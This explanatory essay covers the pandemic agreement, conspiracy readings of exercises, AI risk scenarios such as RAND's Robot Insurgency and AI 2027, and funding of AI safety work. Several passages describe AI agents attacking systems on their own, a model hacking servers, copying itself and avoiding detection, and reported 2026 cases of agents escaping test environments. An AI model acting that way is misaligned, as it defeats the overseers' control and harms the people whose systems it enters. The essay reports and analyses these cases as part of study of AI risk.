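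Sandman's most demanding advice is to admit errors and apologise for them. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, WHO hired his wife and colleague, Jody Lanard, to draft guidelines on communicating during outbreaks. She proposed six, and WHO adopted all of them except "Admit and apologize for errors." The CDC has since partly followed this advice. Osterholm praises the agency for inviting outsiders to review its response to COVID and publicly acknowledging significant shortcomings. He wants Congress to set up a commission, like the one on the 9/11 attacks, to investigate what worked and what failed without assuming the answers.

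Politicians have made that kind of candour much riskier. *Fauci Pleads the Fifth at Senate Hearing on COVID* (Popli, 2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul, who had repeatedly said that Fauci belonged behind bars, summoned him to a hearing on 29 July and released about 1,100 pages of Fauci's pandemic diary beforehand. President Biden had pardoned Fauci for his conduct in office, but the pardon doesn't cover false statements he might make now, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had warned that week of a prosecution for perjury. Fauci, who had testified to Congress hundreds of times, invoked his right against self-incrimination and answered no questions, including whether there was a folder in front of him.

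## The WHO pandemic agreement and the claim that it ends sovereignty

In December 2021, governments agreed to negotiate how countries should help one another in the next pandemic. On 20 May 2025, the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member states vote, adopted the resulting WHO Pandemic Agreement. Opponents had been saying since 2022 that it would let WHO order lockdowns and vaccinations in any country. The text explicitly denies WHO that power. But the opponents' fear had some basis, because some governments had proposed in parallel talks that WHO's advice be made binding.

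### What the agreement requires

Most of the duties fall on national governments. The agreement (WHO, 2025) requires each country that joins to plan for preventing and detecting outbreaks, protect its health workers and strengthen its drug regulator. Phrases such as "subject to the availability of resources" qualify many of these duties, so a government could often use them to justify doing very little. Countries promise to promote the transfer of medical technology only "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as "willingly undertaken".

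The agreement's firmest commitment is to share vaccines, tests and treatments. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and drug makers that join the scheme would sign binding contracts with WHO. In a pandemic, each company would aim to make 20% of its output available to WHO as it was produced. It would donate at least 10% of its output, and WHO could buy the rest of its share at affordable prices. A company that made a billion doses and met the target would donate at least 100 million, offer WHO up to 100 million more at affordable prices, and have 800 million left for other buyers.

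Under Article 22, nothing in the agreement gives WHO's staff or its director-general "any authority to direct, order, alter or otherwise prescribe" a country's laws or policies (The World and Japan Database, 2025). WHO cannot require measures such as travel bans, vaccination mandates or lockdowns. The agreement also has little enforcement. The body that reviews countries' progress must be "non-punitive", disputes go to arbitration only if both sides consent, and a country can give notice to leave after two years.

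The agreement passed in committee by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The full Assembly adopted it by consensus the next day. Another 59 countries missed the committee vote, including the United States, which was leaving WHO. Slovakia's prime minister, a critic of COVID vaccines, had insisted on a recorded vote. Italy abstained, citing national sovereignty over health.

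### Why nobody has ratified it

As of December 2026, the agreement binds no country. Countries cannot sign it until the Assembly adopts an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits derived from them, and it takes effect only after 60 have ratified it. Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026 and, after more talks in November, are now aiming for May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

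The main dispute is between the European Union and a large group of developing countries led by the African states. *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises 'Ideological Polarisation'* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that the African states want regional centres to control pathogen data and release it only to companies that have already signed contracts. The EU prefers open databases and several routes to access. Its chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, complained that the annex was holding the agreement "hostage" to ideology. According to Ramakrishnan (2026), countries had still not agreed in September on what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential".

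Sovereignty is therefore one reason the agreement is delayed, because African governments want to keep control of their samples and data until they are sure of getting something in return. This is a different concern from the one American critics raised.

### Where the lockdown claim came from

Critics often confused the agreement with the International Health Regulations, an older set of rules on reporting outbreaks and handling international travel. The Regulations bind 196 countries (European Commission, 2024). In January 2022 the Biden administration proposed amendments to them. On 9 May Michele Bachmann, a former Republican congresswoman, said on Steve Bannon's podcast that the amendments would have all nations "cede their sovereignty" over health care decisions to WHO.

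Ten days later the Fox News host Tucker Carlson told a much larger audience that the administration was about to hand WHO power over "the intimate aspects" of their lives. He also said that the amendments would be combined into a new treaty, which countries would start adopting that weekend. But the treaty was being negotiated separately and took three more years.

The American amendments were fairly modest. PolitiFact found that they would have made WHO share information about outbreaks sooner and offer countries advice and expertise. The only penalty for a country that refused help would have been publicity. When asked about Carlson's claim, WHO's communications director, Gabby Stern, wrote "News to me" on Twitter (Meyer, 2022, *Why Tucker Carlson is wrong about the World Health Organization*). Her joke gave worried viewers no information.

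The critics got better evidence later in 2022, when governments proposed about 300 further amendments to the Regulations. Two of them would have deleted the word "non-binding" from the definitions of WHO's recommendations (WHO, *Technical recommendations of the Review Committee regarding Amendments to the IHR*, 2023). Another would have committed countries to following the director-general's recommendations in an emergency. The Regulations already allow WHO to recommend vaccination requirements and quarantine, mostly for travellers. If the proposals had all passed, WHO would have gained a limited version of the power its critics described, but it would still have had no police or courts to enforce it.

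Meryl Nass, an American doctor who campaigns against WHO's plans, argued in a document about the draft that WHO could ban certain medicines because its recommendations would be binding. But the clause she quotes would have had WHO ask countries to relax health measures that it found "disproportionate or excessive", which is closer to lifting a lockdown than imposing one. She was right, though, that deleting "non-binding" would matter.

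### How negotiators answered

Negotiators dropped these proposals. A draft of April 2024 no longer committed countries to following WHO's recommendations, and the text of 27 May again called those recommendations "non-binding", according to the Canadian news site Western Standard. The Assembly adopted the amended Regulations five days later. *IHR amendments and the “pandemic agreement” an Israeli perspective* recounts that in April several members of Israel's parliament told their government in a letter that WHO would be able to intervene in countries' policies without a vote. By then negotiators were already removing the wording that came closest to justifying this complaint.

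An early draft of the agreement, which was negotiated in separate talks, affirmed national sovereignty. When an Instagram post citing an article in *The Epoch Times* revived the claim in February 2023, PolitiFact (2023) pointed to that principle and rated the claim false. An expert who had helped with the draft told Ford (2023), in *Fact Check*, that only federal, state and local authorities could decide on measures in the United States. Negotiators later added Article 22. Its list of forbidden orders matches the rumour so closely that they probably wrote it as a reply.

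The fact-checkers were right about the American amendments and the agreement. But "false" was an incomplete answer in early 2023, when the proposals to delete "non-binding" were still under discussion in the other talks. Anyone who had seen the proposed deletion could easily conclude that the fact-checkers were hiding it. It would have been better to explain that some governments had asked for binding powers, that the proposal needed wide support to pass, and that readers could follow what happened to the clause. Campaigners can fairly say that they opposed a real proposal that failed, though many governments disliked it too.

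The critics also had a good point about procedure. Amendments to the Regulations bind every country that does not reject them by a deadline, so a government can take on new duties by doing nothing, without a vote in its parliament. The agreement, by contrast, binds only countries that ratify it. In the United States, Republican senators wanted a law requiring the Senate's consent to any such agreement. That demand is reasonable even if WHO does not intend to weaken any country's sovereignty.

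### Cost, patents, fairness and closed doors

More serious objections to the agreement got much less attention. Countries are to maintain or increase their pandemic spending "as necessary", but the agreement doesn't set an amount. The Assembly that adopted it also raised WHO's membership fees by 20% and approved a two-year budget of $4.2 billion, according to WHO's *Seventy-eighth World Health Assembly* (2025). That money pays for all of WHO's work, not just the agreement, but a taxpayer could reasonably ask what the new duties would cost.

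Neither side is satisfied with the text on patents. More than 80 developing countries want the annex to oblige companies to share technology and license their products to other manufacturers. Companies argue that such terms would discourage them from investing in vaccines they may never sell. The World Socialist Web Site, a Trotskyist publication, headlined its article *After 4 years of negotiations, World Health Assembly adopts toothless Pandemic Agreement* (2025). "Toothless" is a more accurate criticism of the agreement's enforcement than Carlson's.

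The argument about fairness comes from COVID, when many poorer countries shared samples quickly and then waited longest for vaccines. They now want companies to sign contracts before receiving any data. Zampetti calls this approach "transactional", and it could slow research if scientists have to wait for lawyers. But goodwill got these countries little in 2021, and they want contracts because promises made between pandemics may not be kept during the next one.

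The public has also had little part in the talks. Patnaik (2026), in *Global Health Negotiations Proceed in the Backdrop of Elections at the WHO*, describes covering "closed-door negotiations" from the corridors in November. WHO publishes some material, and under the 2025 resolution it was to release countries' opening proposals for the annex unless a country objected. Diplomats need some privacy to make concessions, but people who can't see the bargaining have to rely on leaked drafts and on whoever is willing to explain them.

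### What the United States did next

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from WHO and leave both sets of talks. The withdrawal took effect a year later. In July 2025 the administration formally rejected the amended Regulations, which would otherwise have bound the United States even outside WHO. The health department, led by Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the amendments would let WHO order global lockdowns. Negotiators had dealt with that claim a year earlier, and the adopted text still called WHO's recommendations non-binding.

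The government also scaled back its own preparedness work. In March 2026, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and studies biological threats, held a workshop for specialists from government, universities and industry. The workshop summary in *Biosecurity 2026* (Buchanan, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes a "stand down" of several national biosecurity institutions, including the White House office that coordinated them. It also reports that many experts think the country is more vulnerable to biological threats than ever before.

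The same summary is less gloomy about strategy. Participants agreed that the administration had largely kept to existing plans, since the National Biodefense Strategy was still in force and a new global health strategy reused much of the one it replaced. But the country had lost many of the people who would carry out those plans. The summary, by Buchanan and colleagues, records opinions from a two-day meeting and gives no figures for lost staff or money.

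### How much the sovereignty claim explains

The claim did not start the US withdrawal from WHO. Trump first gave notice in July 2020, almost two years before Bachmann's interview, and President Biden cancelled it. Trump's 2025 order blamed WHO's handling of COVID, its failure to reform, political influence from other member states and the size of American payments. Participants at Livermore mentioned another motive, countering Russian disinformation and China's influence in international health bodies. It is hard to see how leaving WHO would reduce China's influence there. The claim's role is clearer in Argentina, whose government cited sovereignty when it announced its own departure in February 2025.

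The claim's influence is clearest in the rejection of the amended Regulations, because the health department gave it as a reason. But an administration already leaving WHO might have rejected the amendments anyway. The claim probably also made rejection politically easier, since voters who had heard for three years that WHO wanted to run their lives were unlikely to object, but no one has measured that effect.

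The Livermore summary does not connect the sovereignty claim to the closure of preparedness offices. Buchanan and colleagues describe nearly 30 years of "boom-and-bust" in White House interest in biosecurity, along with fatigue after COVID and low trust in public health. The state laws limiting health officials' powers came from a similar distrust of distant authority, but most were about governors and local officials, not WHO. The claim also did not stop the agreement, which passed with no votes against it and is now stalled by a dispute over vaccines and data.

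### International rules for AI

The United Nations is now asking governments for something similar on AI. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries should agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to "evaluate and verify" their risks. A year is very little time, given that governments needed almost three and a half years for the main text of the pandemic agreement and still haven't finished the annex.

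Countries are now making the fairness argument about AI too. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips for poorer countries. Governments that lack computing power may support safety rules only if they get access to it, much as African states have made sharing pathogen samples conditional on access to vaccines.

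Sovereignty objections appeared well before Guterres's speech. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance" of AI. In February 2026 the United States was one of two countries that voted against the members proposed for a UN scientific panel on AI, and it called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. Some critics also accuse AI risk groups of serving foreign interests, a charge about money that a later section covers.

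Unlike Carlson, Kratsios was stating a policy about who should govern AI, which no fact-check could refute. Guterres's framework also has no text yet, so nobody can say whether its "independent oversight" would mean publishing reports or inspecting data centres. If its supporters don't explain the phrase, critics will supply the most alarming reading. A draft should specify from the start what the overseer can do, to whom, and who can overrule it.

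AI risk groups can't just copy Article 22. WHO's members could truthfully say they gave up no power over their own laws, because the agreement depends on voluntary cooperation. Some AI proposals would require much more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants to stop companies from building superhuman AI, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would cap the computing power used to train models and have inspectors monitor large clusters of chips. A country that joined would give up some of its freedom to act, as countries do when they accept nuclear inspectors. Supporters of such a treaty can argue that the safety is worth the loss and that legislatures should vote on it, but critics will be right to object if supporters claim that countries give up nothing.

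## AI scenario exercises and how outsiders read them

Suspicion of pandemic exercises spread to cyberattack exercises before most people had heard of AI risk groups. The link was the World Economic Forum, which co-hosted Event 201, a pandemic exercise, and less than nine months later co-hosted one about cyberattacks.

### Cyber Polygon and the "digital pandemic"

On 8 July 2020 the Forum's cybersecurity centre, Russia's state-owned Sberbank and the bank's subsidiary BI.ZONE held an online exercise called Cyber Polygon. Technical teams from 120 organisations in 29 countries practised responding to an attack on a company's data and reputation, according to Cyber Polygon (2020). A much larger audience watched a livestream of talks by speakers including Tony Blair and the head of Interpol.

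The organisers' theme was how to prevent a "digital pandemic". Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, said in his opening speech that COVID would seem "a small disturbance in comparison to a major cyber attack". The Forum repeated the comparison in a January 2021 video, warning that a cyberattack could spread ten times faster than the virus.

People who thought the Forum had rehearsed the COVID-19 pandemic now heard its founder describe a cyber pandemic. Vedmore and Webb's *From "Event 201" to "Cyber Polygon"* (2021) compared the Cyber Polygon simulation to Event 201 and said it "may have been more than a typical planning exercise". The same month, The Sociable's *Prepping for a cyber pandemic* (2021) asked whether the next Cyber Polygon would prove as "prophetic" as the pandemic exercises. That July, Korinth's *Announcing an attack* (2021) argued that since Event 201, people had to take the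 Forum's exercises and warnings "extremely seriously". The following January, Kulkarni's *False* (2022) checked a claim that the 2021 exercise was part of a plan to shut down the internet worldwide.

On 8 July 2022, millions of customers of the Canadian company Rogers lost phone and internet service for nearly a day. The organisers of Cyber Polygon had announced that date for that year's exercise but postponed it. Lead Stories' *Cyber Polygon Did Not Release Plans for Canada's Telecom Outage* (2022) describes a TikTok video about a "Planned Cyber attack yesterday" and a YouTube commentator who thought the outage was a "test run" for a bigger one. Rogers blamed its own software update, and the head of Canada's telecoms regulator told a parliamentary committee that there had been no cyberattack.

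The Forum had made these stories easier to tell. Mimikama (2023) found that a clip in which Schwab seems to announce an attack was 35 seconds taken from a speech of more than 11 minutes. Cercone (2023), in *This World Economic Forum video doesn't prove any COVID-19 conspiracy*, rated as false the claim that the 2021 video was a coded confession about COVID. He was right that the video mentioned COVID only as an analogy, but the analogy was a poor choice for an organisation that many people already accused of planning COVID.

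Critics would have done better to ask why the Forum was practising cyberdefence with a Russian state bank. Two years later the Forum's head of media, Yann Zopf, told O'Brien that it saw many signs of "pro-Putin, state-backed activity" in the online campaign against it.

People seem to have been suspicious of Cyber Polygon mainly because of its host and its pandemic theme. A small charity could probably run AI exercises for years without anyone outside the field noticing. A famous institution, or a group whose scenario reaches a million readers, is more exposed to suspicion.

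### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about competition between countries and companies to build advanced AI. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) studied 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. They say the game is meant to explore plausible futures and to make people more aware of catastrophic risks from AI. The second purpose makes it partly advocacy, as Dark Winter was.

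In the standard version, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. The facilitator then works out the results from each team's budget, its scores for military, cyber and "soft" power, and sometimes a die roll. Teams compete to reach "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did.

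Most games had eight to twelve players. The players included students and staff of AI companies, insurers and think tanks. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most useful ways to do good and often worry about AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance or was training to do so.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that teams very often stole one another's models and research secrets, and that a country losing the race often used force to stop the leader from deploying its system. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game.

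The paper openly states the limits of this evidence. Three of its authors helped to design the game, ran it and supplied the recollections that the study analyses. They acknowledge that they pushed stories "in particular directions", and they had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. The players were mostly young, educated and well-off people from Europe and North America. When every team deploys its AI, the cause could be the rules, the kind of person who plays or a real pressure on companies, and the study cannot separate these causes.

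The designers also made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, because they wanted players to conclude that progress might be faster than expected. The faster pace also kept the game's politics familiar. Dark Winter's designers had similarly chosen their infection rate for dramatic effect. Real AI progress then turned out closer to the game's pace than the designers had expected. Players should still know whether a number is the designer's best estimate or was chosen to make a point.

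Opponents could easily use one sentence in the study as they used Schwab's speech. The facilitators write that they have "grown more accepting of the notion of China 'winning' an AI race". They then explain that they mean a China bound by an agreement protecting Western countries' autonomy, and that they are comparing this outcome with a global catastrophe. A campaigner who accuses AI risk groups of serving foreign interests could quote those words without the explanation.

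### RAND's Day After AGI

RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series of exercises on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of one scenario, Robot Insurgency, held over two months starting in spring 2025. RAND wanted to learn what information, tools and plans the US government would lack in such a crisis.

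The players act as the president's senior national security advisers for two hours. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. By the second turn, a week later, intelligence officials have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread worldwide and begun to take over factories, and nobody knows their goals.

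The players most wanted to know who had attacked, because the possible responses conflicted. If China was responsible, they would mobilise against it, but if the agents were acting alone, they would need China's help to lock down networks. They also wanted ways to shut off particular systems without shutting off everything. In two of the runs, they discussed how shutdown switches might affect security and civil rights, a subject missing from Event 201's recommendations.

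Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across RAND's four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth run, so it is much better evidence of how officials would react than the other three, but RAND presents the findings from all four together.

Smith and colleagues list the players' departments and types of job, but not their names. Anonymity may let serving officials speak more freely, but it may also reduce public confidence. In an interview about the Forum's closed meetings, Kathleen Hall Jamieson told Tulp (2023, *Davos conspiracy theories*) that when there is a lot of ambiguity "it's very easy to fill in narratives".

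### AI 2027 and its "best guess"

The AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, used tabletop exercises to help write its scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* says that about 25 exercises informed the scenario, along with feedback from more than 100 people. Its introduction does not describe the players or the rules, so readers have little way of telling which events came from a game and which from the team's own forecasts.

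In the story, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that speed up its own research, while China tries to catch up and plans to steal its models. During 2027 the agents go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which it slows.

The Johns Hopkins centre could truthfully say in January 2020 that Event 201 was not a prediction. The same can't be said of *AI 2027*, which calls its scenario a "best guess" and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author and a former OpenAI researcher, described it more carefully on a Lawfare podcast as "a scenario forecast", the future he and his co-authors thought likeliest among many, and said the real future would probably differ from it in many ways.

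Both of his statements can be true. The AI Futures Project gives the example of three shocks that could delay AI, a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30% chance. None of them belongs in a story about what is likeliest, because each is more likely not to happen. But if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − 0.7^3 ≈ 66%.

So a story made only of the likeliest events can leave out something that will probably happen.

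The year in the title has a similar problem. In November 2025, AI 2027 was updated with a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' modal (single most likely) year for AGI, and that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 10% in each of the next two years, and spreads the other 53% over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but AGI is more likely than not to arrive after 2030.

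The note is accurate, but it came seven months after publication, and by then many people knew the scenario mainly by its title. Almost a million people had visited the website within a few weeks. The authors gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI, and Kokotajlo was a guest of the broadcaster Glenn Beck. Beck had discussed both Event 201 and NTI's monkeypox exercise, so some of his audience had already heard about exercises that seemed to come true.

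Readers also had a possible conflict of interest to consider. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario to make it livelier, mentions that Jonas Vollmer of the project team works for a venture capital firm that invested early in Anthropic. Alexander offers this as evidence that the firm is good at forecasting AI, but it also connects a member of the team to an investor in the industry the story describes. Alexander was right to disclose this, though he could have pointed out that it was an interest as well as a credential.

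One advantage of publishing a forecast over running a stress test such as Robot Insurgency is that other people can check the forecast and bet on it. The AI Futures Project invited sceptics to bet against its scenario. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit risked $800 to win $100 by betting that the scenario would prove less accurate than one Kokotajlo had written in 2021.

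### What critics said about the forecast

Some of the best criticism was about the mathematics. One model assumed that the length of tasks AI can do would double faster and faster. Peter Johnson, a commenter, pointed out that this assumption largely decided the result, since the model would predict AGI within a few years even if it started from "a sloth with an abacus". The forecasters replied that the trend did not apply to such a starting point and that they had relied more on a second model. But they admitted the method was "quick-and-dirty" and said they should make its influence clearer.

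Steve Newman objected to the speed of progress predicted in AI 2027. AI 2027 estimated that researchers without AI's help would need about a hundred years to reach full superintelligence, and that AI would cut this to about a year. That works only if AI speeds up nearly every part of the research. If just 5% of the work can't be sped up, that part alone takes five years. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law.

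Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research answered that by then the AI would be better than the best humans at every part of the research, so no task would have to wait for a person. He conceded that computing power could still be a bottleneck, since an AI may think of experiments faster than it can run them. Computing power seems the right thing to disagree about, because cleverer researchers might need fewer experiments, but nobody knows how many fewer.

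Max Harms doubted the politics. He thought several companies would race closely, with no single leader, and that China would not fall clearly behind. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained argued that AI would do well on tests long before it was reliable enough for important work.

These are fair criticisms of judgement, and the authors treated them that way. They quoted their critics at length, linked to them and answered most of their main points. It helped that nobody accused the authors of wanting a catastrophe.

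### How the dates moved

The authors then published a new forecasting model with later dates. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes "substantial errors" in such coverage. Some of the confusion probably came from comparing the year in the scenario's title with the new median forecast. The newspaper did quote Kokotajlo explaining that the authors had expected a date later than 2027 from the start and had since moved it slightly later.

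In the next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo instead moved his median for an "automated coder" earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a self-assessment, judged that by mid-2026 reality was moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It called the scenario's section on early 2026, about AI automating coding, "very on-point". It also acknowledged that, contrary to the scenario, China had not yet merged its AI projects into one, and that public concern about AI had not risen in a survey as expected. It calculated that if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

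That is a good record for a scenario that many readers thought absurdly fast. But the authors did the grading themselves, and they say the result depends on which measures they include. An outside grader working from a fixed list of predictions would be more convincing.

The same update also acknowledges that the authors had not made clear whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if only technical limits held AI companies back. Their supporting documents implied the first, while some authors had been assuming the second. A reader in 2025 therefore could not reliably tell whether a new law might change the dates. The authors have now settled on the second meaning.

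Revising a forecast is good practice, but critics can describe any change of date as a failed prophecy or a retreat. The AI Futures Project now plans to update its forecasts about once a quarter, which should help because readers will come to expect small changes in both directions. Public health officials who presented each change in their advice as settled fact did not prepare people to expect further changes.

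### Can a story about a race encourage one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could be dangerous even if no race was under way, because people who think they are racing take less care. The same worry applies to scenarios. In *AI 2027*, the leading company wants to win "twin arms races" against China and its American competitors. The *AI 2027* team's reply to Harms added that even a small lead would become a big gap in capabilities. A government official who believes this has a strong reason to hurry.

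In its defence, AI 2027 ends in disaster if the race continues, and it states that the scenario is not a recommendation. AI companies and governments were already competing hard before it was published in April 2025, so leaving out the race would have made the scenario less accurate. It would also have been hard to warn people about the danger without describing it.

It is hard to measure how much a story adds to a race already driven by money and national rivalry. Exercises are easier to study, because organisers can question players before and after a game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention a separate study using surveys and interviews to learn how Intelligence Rising affects its players. It would be useful to ask players whether the game left them wanting their own country to speed up or slow down AI development.

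### When a real event resembles a scenario

In 2026, AI companies disclosed that some of their agents had left test environments and got into other systems. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, whose first turn is set in late 2025 or early 2026, is about uncontrolled agents that attack through computer networks. In *AI 2027*, a safety team finds in January 2027 that a model might be able to hack into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. Anyone who wanted to treat these scenarios as Mikki Willis treated Event 201 could cite their similarities to the 2026 disclosures.

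RAND's story resembles the 2026 events only in its theme. In the story, 26 people die, the agents spread around the world, and the government struggles to learn who is responsible. In 2026, the companies themselves disclosed what their agents had done.

A thematic match between a scenario and a later event is also nearly certain, because people who write AI scenarios keep returning to the same few dangers, such as escaped agents, stolen models and a crisis over Taiwan. If someone steals a model next year, the theft will resemble something players did in many games of Intelligence Rising, but the resemblance will prove very little, as with Event 201.

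But AI companies can't respond to suspicion as NTI did. NTI never had the monkeypox virus, while an AI company builds its agents, designs their tests and decides how securely to contain them. So a critic who says the company caused an incident may be right, and the dispute is then about whether the company acted deliberately, was careless or was unlucky.

A charge of hype would also be more plausible for an AI incident than it was for a virus. A frightening incident shows customers and investors how capable a product is, and it helps AI risk groups argue for rules and raise money. But a company that admits losing control of its agents risks investigations, lawsuits and worried customers. Because there are motives both to exaggerate incidents and to hide them, guessing at motives will not settle whether an incident was real.

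Published records would help much more. The company should publish a dated account of what the agents did, and the owner of the system they entered should publish its own. Outside investigators should have access to the logs and the right to disagree with the company in public. The investigators will be more convincing if they do not share a funder with the people who wrote the scenario.

AI risk groups should also be careful about claiming credit when events match their scenarios. A group that announces "we predicted this" each time is counting hits and ignoring misses, as believers in planned outbreaks do. Such claims also make it harder to say later that the scenario was only an exercise. The AI Futures Project sets a better example by listing its misses next to its successes.

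### Rewriting an announcement

RAND's report on Robot Insurgency is already more open than most, because it describes the players, the method and the funders near the front. But a journalist would have to put the important facts together from several pages. An announcement based on the facts in that report could read like this:

> **An exercise about a fictional AI cyberattack**
>
> In 2025 RAND ran the same two-hour exercise four times to learn what the US government would need to know, and what tools it would lack, if AI agents attacked American computer systems. Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places, and analysts from RAND and other organisations filled the rest. We invented the attack, the deaths, the intelligence reports and the AI agents, but the government departments and the kinds of computer weakness in the story are real. The exercise is not a forecast, and we have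 not estimated how likely such an attack is. We chose an extreme case because the harm could be very large, although nobody knows how it might come about. RAND paid for this work from its own income and from gifts. The donors, or the organisations that recommended gifts, include Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Longview, Founders Pledge, Jaan Tallinn, Ergo Impact, DALHAP Investments and Charlottes och Fredriks Stiftelse. They had no influence over our findings.

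This version leaves out the name Robot Insurgency, which would look alarming in a screenshot and reveals little about the purpose. It also leaves out the fictional date, since RAND could number the days instead. RAND could improve it further by saying how much each donor gave and which donors also fund campaigns on AI policy.

Organisers will be most tempted to soften the sentence about probability, but one reader will take a word like "plausible" to mean 1% and another 40%. The designers should give their estimate or say that they have none. The sentence also prevents RAND from later taking credit for predicting an attack that it declined to forecast.

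An announcement like this will not stop a determined believer, just as the Johns Hopkins centre's disclaimers did not. It is mainly meant to give reporters and fact-checkers details they can check as soon as a rumour starts. It would also be duller than the original, so fewer people might read it.

*AI 2027* is a forecast, so it would need a different sentence about probability. In April 2025, it could have stated on its first page that 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI but that AGI would probably come later.

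## Who pays for AI risk work, and the campaign against it

Open Philanthropy paid for Event 201 and was among the donors behind RAND's AI exercise. Now called Coefficient Giving, it is by far the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk. Since late 2025, officials, investors and rival campaigners have described its funding as a plot to frighten Americans about AI. They are often right about who paid whom, but they have much less evidence for their claims about the funding's purpose, and their most quoted number is badly misleading.

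### One donor's share

Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025) describes the funder and Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna give, as "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding", but does not state a percentage. It estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to climate work ($9–15 billion in 2023) as to AI safety in 2024. That would put all philanthropic funding for AI safety that year at $450–750 million.

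Published figures for 2025 suggest about $400 million from Coefficient and perhaps $150 million from the other main funders combined, which would make Coefficient's share around 70%. These figures are rough because funders don't publish every grant and sometimes pass money through one another.

Coefficient says it wants other donors to fund the field too, because they could correct its blind spots and because many of its grantees don't want to get most of their money from a single source. It also concedes that some conservative groups doing useful work on AI policy "may not be a good fit for Good Ventures", which lends some support to critics who say the field's money leans to one side of politics.

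### Fellows in government, reporters in newsrooms

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that paid the salaries of fellows working on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies. That December it reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI.

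Outside groups have long paid for government fellows. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since the 1970s, with scientific societies paying their salaries. But those societies cover many fields, whereas Horizon's AI fellows depended heavily on one donor with firm views about the subject they were advising on. Many fellows probably disagree with the donor, but constituents should be able to find out who pays the person drafting their senator's questions.

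The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism similarly places fellows at outlets such as Bloomberg, *TIME* and the *Guardian* and pays their salaries, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Its donors have included Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* covered the arrangement in December 2025. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a news site on AI policy whose main funder is Coefficient. Transformer discloses this funding in its articles, and it is relevant here too because some of the best reporting on these disputes comes from Transformer.

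### Election money on both sides

American campaign law makes some of this money hard to trace. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but must name its donors. Nonprofits organised under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code generally don't have to, so critics call them "dark money" groups. Four organisations matter most.

| Group | What it wants | Money reported | Known donors | Must name donors? |
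|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public First Action | AI safeguards | over $80 million by 30 June 2026 | Anthropic ($20 million) | No |
| Leading the Future | One federal standard, light regulation | $125 million raised in 2025 | Andreessen Horowitz, Greg and Anna Brockman, Joe Lonsdale, Ron Conway | Yes |
| Build American AI | Same as Leading the Future, through advertising | $10 million campaign | Leading the Future | No |
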